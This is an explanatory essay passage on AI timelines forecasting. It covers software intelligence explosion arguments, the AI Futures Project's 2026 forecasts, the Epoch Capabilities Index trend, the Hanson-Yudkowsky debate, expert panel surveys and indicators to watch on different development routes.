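In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that a runaway feedback loop is possible even without more chips. They think evidence on how research effort has improved AI algorithms suggests that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, which in this model means an *r* above 1. They consider two bottlenecks, the months it takes to train a new system from scratch and the large amount of computing power that many experiments require. They respond that better algorithms have historically made both training and experiments more efficient. If that continues, each round of research could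 take less time than the last.

Doubling the amount of research labour may not double the speed of research. In the model that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic, research goes only 1.46 times as fast if AI becomes twice as capable but researchers can run no more experiments than before. With an *r* of 1.2, each doubling of capability would then take 22% longer than the last, whereas it would take 11% less time if research speed also doubled. Without more experiments, progress would accelerate only if *r* were above about 1.8.

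If the improved software also halves the computing power that each experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Research then goes twice as fast again, and the threshold returns to 1. The argument about bottlenecks is therefore largely about whether useful experiments need less computing power as software improves. The requirement may not fall if researchers have to test new methods on models as large as the ones they hope to build. The bottleneck would also be worse than in Tadepalli's model if labour could not replace experiments at all, because extra AI researchers would then just wait for results.

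Some evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI can save computing power, including AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time and the efficient choice of experiments in *TasteVal*. Neither result shows that such savings can keep compounding. Davidson and Houlden's later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, relies heavily on the same 2024 estimates as Eth and Davidson, so it is not an independent check on *r*.

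The rapid progress at Anthropic is a better test, but its causes are disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, again attributes much of it to extra computing power for experiments. He cites a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which doubling this computing power relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI contributed no more than before.

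He also doubts that AI has sped up researchers as much as they report. In the same model, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its computing power. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

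But the OpenAI question compared the best models with GPT-5.2, an earlier model, so the answers leave out the help that GPT-5.2 already gave with research. They also come from a different company. Tadepalli himself expects the true figure to be higher. Even so, the two sets of figures differ enough to leave the strength of the feedback loop very uncertain.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, updated its forecasts in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast two milestones. The first is the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than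 top human experts at virtually all tasks and would comfortably count as general AI. They give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The forecast assumes that direct engineering will continue and that AI systems will gradually take over from the human engineers. The last stage resembles the tool route because AI systems design a more general successor, but these systems would be agents that run their own experiments, not tools that only report designs to people. The forecast does not depend on simulated evolution. Even if that route had an independent 5% chance of succeeding by the same date, it would raise a 50% forecast only to 52.5%.

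The largest single influence was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Lifland and colleagues take the part due to AI as a speed-up of 1.7 times, and use several methods to estimate when the first milestone will arrive:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher | Does progress speed up further? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research judgement | July or September 2027 | No |
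| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 | No |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI does | Late 2027 | No |
| Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 | Yes, because it assumes a software feedback loop |
| The group's full model, limited to runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 | Yes |

The dates for this milestone are fairly early even without further acceleration from a stronger feedback loop. The full model gives an earlier date partly because it includes that loop and partly because it usually starts from a higher estimate of AI's current research judgement. All the methods assume that recent trends will continue, and several use the same data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent methods would be.

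The group's method from August shows how sensitive such extrapolations are to the assumed doubling time. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead) forecasts the Automated Coder, an earlier milestone where a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's version of the simplest model assumes that AI had doubled engineers' speed by then, that the milestone requires a twentyfold speed-up, and that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the gain doubled every ten months instead, the date would be early 2030.

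The full forecasts from August were also far apart:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three months later, Lifland expected the more advanced research milestone in 2027, more than two years before his August median for the coding milestone. In August, a speed-up of 1.7 times by November had less than a 4% chance under even the fastest version of the group's full model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's error but reached no firm conclusion. Keeping only the runs that match the new figure is a reasonable quick update, but it still relies on a model in which that figure was very unlikely. If AI's true contribution was much smaller, as Tadepalli argues, much of the reason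 for changing the forecast disappears.

The forecast for general AI depends more on feedback, because it requires a second large advance within months of the first. Tadepalli objects that METR's evidence covers only AI research. Other fields may need data that AI systems can collect only slowly, and faster AI research might not remove that obstacle. If he is right, AI could overtake human AI researchers in 2027 and still take years to match people in most other work.

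The dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Lifland and colleagues want companies to slow down, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

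## Why these routes make progress hard to forecast

Forecasts such as Lifland's can move by years within a few months because nobody knows how much work remains before general AI, and visible progress on each route is a poor measure of how much remains.

### Searches that show little before they succeed

A search can fail for years and then succeed without warning. In the Avida experiment, none of the 50 populations rewarded only for EQU evolved it, and their scores could not show whether any was getting close.

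If a search has the same 5% chance of success every year, the median remaining wait is about 13.5 years, both at the start and after 20 years of failure. In practice people don't know the yearly chance, so each failure makes success look less likely. If every yearly chance from 0% to 100% initially seems equally plausible, the estimated chance of success in the next year is 1 in (*n* + 2) after *n* failures. That estimate falls from 1 in 12 after ten years to 1 in 42 after forty, so a forecaster who looked only at past results would be most pessimistic just before the search succeeded.

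This problem should be smaller for direct engineering, because engineers get partial results along the way. Tsvi, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, doubts that these help much. He thinks a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through a very rich search that tested how well each brain design learned over an animal's life, and people have found few of them so far. In his view, a language model can succeed at more and more tasks without the missing ideas, so its growing list of successes does not show how many are missing.

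Abram, who argued the other side of the exchange, pointed out that developers have already changed their methods twice when the old ones reached a limit. A model trained only to predict text can learn little beyond what people write. Training on human ratings raised that limit to what people can recognise as a good answer, and training on problems with checkable answers raised it again. Another participant compared this to whack-a-mole, because Abram could suggest a fix for every known weakness but there would be others that nobody had listed. Abram replied that developers can try again whenever they fail, and that they need to fix only the weaknesses that stop AI from speeding up AI research.

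When they wrote this in 2025, both men thought language models were poor at new mathematics. AI systems have since solved famous open problems, so that part of Tsvi's evidence is now much weaker. Tsvi separately argues that models need far more data than people do. Abram responds by citing the BabyLM Challenge, in which small models reached roughly the level of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, with about as much text as a person learns from.

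### The trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Test scores have risen more steadily than one might expect from Tsvi's argument. Most benchmarks stop being useful within one to three years because the best models get nearly everything right, so Epoch AI links many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it has risen almost linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year.

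Epoch AI fitted this line to record-setting models released up to June 2026. The line predicts a score of 168 for November 12, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released on November 9, scored 174. That is six points, or about five months, ahead of the trend. If the trend still holds, a score that high should occur only about one time in twenty. This is a reason to suspect faster progress, but one model is not enough to establish a new trend.

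A much larger departure began in 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The best scores of earlier models had risen by only about 6 points a year. Extending that trend gives about 146 for November 2026 and does not reach 174 until early 2031. In September 2024, a score of 174 was just over two years away, but someone who trusted the old trend would have predicted it more than four years too late. The index is therefore a good guide while the method of building AI stays much the same. A tool that found a better method could break the trend again.

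Even a steady trend would not give a date for general AI, because nobody knows what score general AI would have. *The Fabled Fable 5* makes this point about AI trend lines in general. At the current rate, the best models, now at 174, would reach 200 in about two years but would need more than five to reach 250.

The index may also leave out some of the abilities that matter. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the index. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees the same curve as a reason to plan for AI that improves much faster than people expect and may eventually build itself. The curve is good evidence of rapid improvement, but it cannot show whether AI will be able to do the rest of the work of building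 AI.

### Large steps or many small ones

Two forecasters can agree on the average time remaining and still disagree about how precisely anyone can predict it. Suppose the remaining work will take ten years on average and consists of equally difficult steps, each of which takes a random length of time:

| Number of steps | Average length of a step | Range that holds 80% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
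| 1 | 10 years | 1.1 to 23 years |
| 4 | 2.5 years | 4.4 to 16.7 years |
| 100 | About 5 weeks | 8.7 to 11.3 years |

Progress that takes a hundred steps is easier to forecast than progress that depends on one, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out over many steps. Forecasters can also correct their estimates as steps are completed, which they can't do when there is only one.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013)* collects an online debate from 2008 about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help to improve one another. For example, a faster computer runs better design software, which helps engineers design an even faster computer. UberTool sells almost nothing and keeps its improvements to itself, planning to continue until its costs are so low that it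 can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what evidence would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Tools often improve one another in bursts, but Hanson thought these bursts usually end quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart had understood the potential of computers earlier than almost anyone, and he had a skilled team working on this plan. Yet the tools did not make the team dramatically more productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team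 broke up. Hanson concluded that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users.

Yudkowsky replied that a successful UberTool would need an innovation on the scale of the first animal brains or human brains. He thought the crucial factor was "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output improves the competitor itself. In his view, human brains had a great deal of it and Engelbart's team had too little. Hanson was not sure he understood the idea and did not see why AI systems would build on their own successes more than teams of people with tools do.

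Today's AI systems can do part of the research, whereas Engelbart's tools, such as the mouse, only helped researchers work. This difference favours Yudkowsky's view. But the improvements these systems have made, such as AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time, look more like Hanson's small insights.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. One is "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Another is how easily competitors learn from each other. He thought farming and industry spread more evenly than earlier innovations mainly because information about them leaked more easily.

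Reasoning models were a large step, but information about them spread quickly. OpenAI released its first ones in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. By Epoch AI's figures, R1 scored three points higher than OpenAI's best September model and three points lower than OpenAI's December version. A large step can therefore surprise forecasters without giving one company a lasting lead.

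The smooth rise of the index does not rule out large steps either, because the total can hide sudden gains on a few benchmarks. General AI needs nearly every ability at once, so its date depends on the last one to arrive. If that were reliable long-term memory, the index could rise steadily for years while memory did not improve.

### Research that outsiders cannot see

AI-assisted research takes place inside companies that have commercial reasons to hide it. Under the terms of METR's assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. METR published its overall conclusion that progress had roughly doubled, and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the removed material was hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

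These gaps matter most for the software feedback loop. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. Tadepalli, by contrast, thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments will hold research back. Outsiders cannot examine METR's evidence to find out which of them is right.

Companies' own reports are not a full substitute. In August, Anthropic said publicly that its speed-up was below a factor of two, but not how close it was. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two, though Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, and METR thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In May, METR had judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report overlooked the possibility that AI could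 greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay written when reasoning models were new, calls AI's effect on AI research the most important indicator, but says outsiders probably won't be able to see it. In the essay's slow scenario, AI only doubles the speed of the researchers looking for new ideas, and by 2035 it has not drastically changed society. In its fast scenario, AI does most of the work of designing, running and evaluating experiments. Published estimates for 2026 do not settle which scenario is closer. Tadepalli calculates from OpenAI's survey a speed-up of about 1.3 times for each researcher, while Cotra estimates about ten times for Anthropic.

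Secrecy is a smaller problem for forecasts that look further ahead. Companies need to sell their models, so most improvements eventually reach the public, and outsiders can then test them. Kinniment and colleagues could report rapid gains in research skills from public models alone, although they also found these skills increasingly hard to measure. A six-month delay makes little difference to a forecast for 2050, but it matters a great deal when forecasting whether AI will take over AI research in 2027.

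### The record of past predictions

People get better at forecasting when they make many similar predictions and soon learn how each turned out. Weather forecasters have this advantage, but no prediction of general AI has ever come true.

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined predictions about AI made since 1950. Among 257 statements, they found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, and they reduced each to a single year. More than a third of these predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The rest varied widely, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet come. They also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from those of other people.

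The comparison with experts was wrong. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts traced the mistake to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. AI Impacts then compared different groups and found that people working specifically on general AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. It also argued that people are more likely to publish a prediction if they expect general AI soon, so any collection of published predictions probably leans towards early dates.

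The other findings do not depend on the spreadsheet error, but they are weaker evidence against current forecasts than they may seem. Until general AI arrives, every predicted arrival date that has passed must be wrong, however skilled the forecaster. These failures show that confident early dates are often wrong, but they cannot show that today's early dates are wrong too.

*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) lists factors that could affect when general AI arrives, instead of relying on past predictions. Progress could slow if chips stopped improving at their usual rate, researchers used up the easy discoveries, society collapsed, or people decided not to build general AI. It could speed up with more hardware, better algorithms, larger datasets, advances in psychology and neuroscience, faster science in general, and incentives to profit or be first.

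Hardware, data, algorithms and money, all on the list, contributed to the progress of the next decade. But the list gives only the direction of each influence, not its size, so a forecaster cannot use it to predict a date. The influences also affect the routes differently. More hardware makes simulated evolution more feasible, while better algorithms give people less reason to try it.

### An expert panel and the people near the AI companies

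The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates than the AI Futures Project. The institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that general AI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, and their median date, on the same assumption, was 2047.

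The 2050 date does not account for the 20% chance that general AI will not arrive this century. Someone who held the median expert's views would therefore give it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and a 50% chance by about 2057.

Each forecast also uses its own standard:

| Forecast | What AI has to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | Beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
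| AI Futures Project | Beat top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Abram, as Tsvi reports his view | Improve itself rapidly and without limit as a general intelligence | About 50% by 2029 |
| Fast scenario in *What Indicators Should We Watch* | Replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity | Hardly before the end of 2028 |

These definitions do not explain the gap between the panel's forecast and the AI Futures Project's. The project forecasts a much earlier date even though its standard is harder to meet, since it requires AI to beat the best experts and not just a very good professional.

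The panel's other conditions could account for some of the delay. The system must be on sale, and most of the panel must agree that it meets the definition. If a company kept a general AI to itself and used it to design successors, as it might on the tool route, the system would not count. Such secrecy seems unlikely to add two decades, though, because competitors would have a strong reason to sell a similar system. The wording may also have confused some readers, since a footnote to the institute's report describes the same milestone as beating top human performance at most non-physical work.

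Forecasts of what a panel will decide are also easy to misread. A reader can mistake a forecast that 30% of the panel will conclude that progress was rapid for a 30% chance of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report after readers pointed out an error of this kind.

Most of the gap therefore seems to be a real difference in belief, partly about how much weight to give recent events. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people in 2025, and again nine months later in 2026, to rate AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a scale that goes up to 10. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, and 74% of all participants moved by no more than one point. By contrast, the forecasting company FutureSearch found that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026, after rapid progress at Anthropic. Revising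 quickly helps if the news bears on when general AI will arrive, but it also makes a forecast swing with every good or bad quarter.

A short-term question about METR's "time horizon" gives some feedback on this. The time horizon is the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On the panel, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median member of the public expected 3 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, so most of the growth that the experts expected in eight months appeared within three weeks.

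The experts also gave a median date of 2030 for an eight-hour time horizon. Even if the horizon doubled only once a year after May 2026, it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. This suggests that the panel was too cautious about software. It is much weaker evidence about 2050, because the panel's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and an expert could be wrong about coding but right that law or management will take much longer.

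The other part of the disagreement is about the route. The AI Futures Project expects AI systems to take over AI research and then improve quickly at everything else. The panel's definition does not mention a route, so panel members may have pictured anything from steady engineering to a software feedback loop. People with different routes in mind can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. If AI research sped up, someone who expects a feedback loop would move their forecast much earlier, but someone who thinks the obstacle is a lack of data from other professions would not.

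### Signs to watch on each route

Since the routes would advance in different ways, forecasters can look for separate signs of each:

| Route | Sign | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-designed agent | AI does a growing share of AI research without people | People are becoming less of a bottleneck | Whether the remaining work is the hardest part |
| Tool-designed agent | Each unit of computing power for experiments brings larger gains | Scarce chips need not stop a feedback loop | Whether AI can find new methods |
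| Simulated evolution | A simulation keeps producing new kinds of creature or behaviour | The search has not stalled | Whether it is heading towards intelligence |
| Simulated evolution | Rich environments take less computation | People can afford longer or more varied searches | Whether the environments reward intelligence |

The share of research done without people can be misleading because most of the speed-up comes as that share nears 100%. By Amdahl's law, the work left to people limits the speed-up to ten times when AI does 90% of the research, and to 100 times when it does 99%. A rise from 90% to 99% looks small on a graph but could matter more than all the earlier increases. The share also depends on how a company counts tasks. If AI runs thousands of small experiments that nobody would have run before, its share goes up even if people still make all the important decisions.

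The compute multiplier in *TasteVal* already measures gains per unit of experimental computing power. The gains would be a stronger sign if they held up when the models could not see the scoring rule, and if methods found in small experiments also worked in full-sized models. A method new to the published literature would be stronger still, but no model produced one in that test. Companies could publish the first two measurements without revealing how their models work, although competitors would learn how fast they were progressing.

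A useful test of simulated evolution would be to run the same simulation ten times longer and see whether new kinds of thing keep appearing. Researchers would first have to agree on what counts as a new kind, and so far they have not. The run would also have to outlast long periods of stasis like those in the Tierra simulation. Even if new kinds kept appearing indefinitely, evolution could still move away from intelligence.

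The benefit of more efficient environments depends on how much of the total computation they use. Eliminating the environment's computation would cut the total only tenfold if it accounted for 90% of a simulation, but by more than seven orders of magnitude if every worm needed its own copy of *Minecraft*.

A full rerun of evolution would be impossible to hide, because it would need far more electricity than the world produces. If simulated evolution ever surprises forecasters, it will be because somebody has found a way to do it with vastly less computation. That discovery might be a single large step, and the years before it could look just like the stagnation of earlier experiments.
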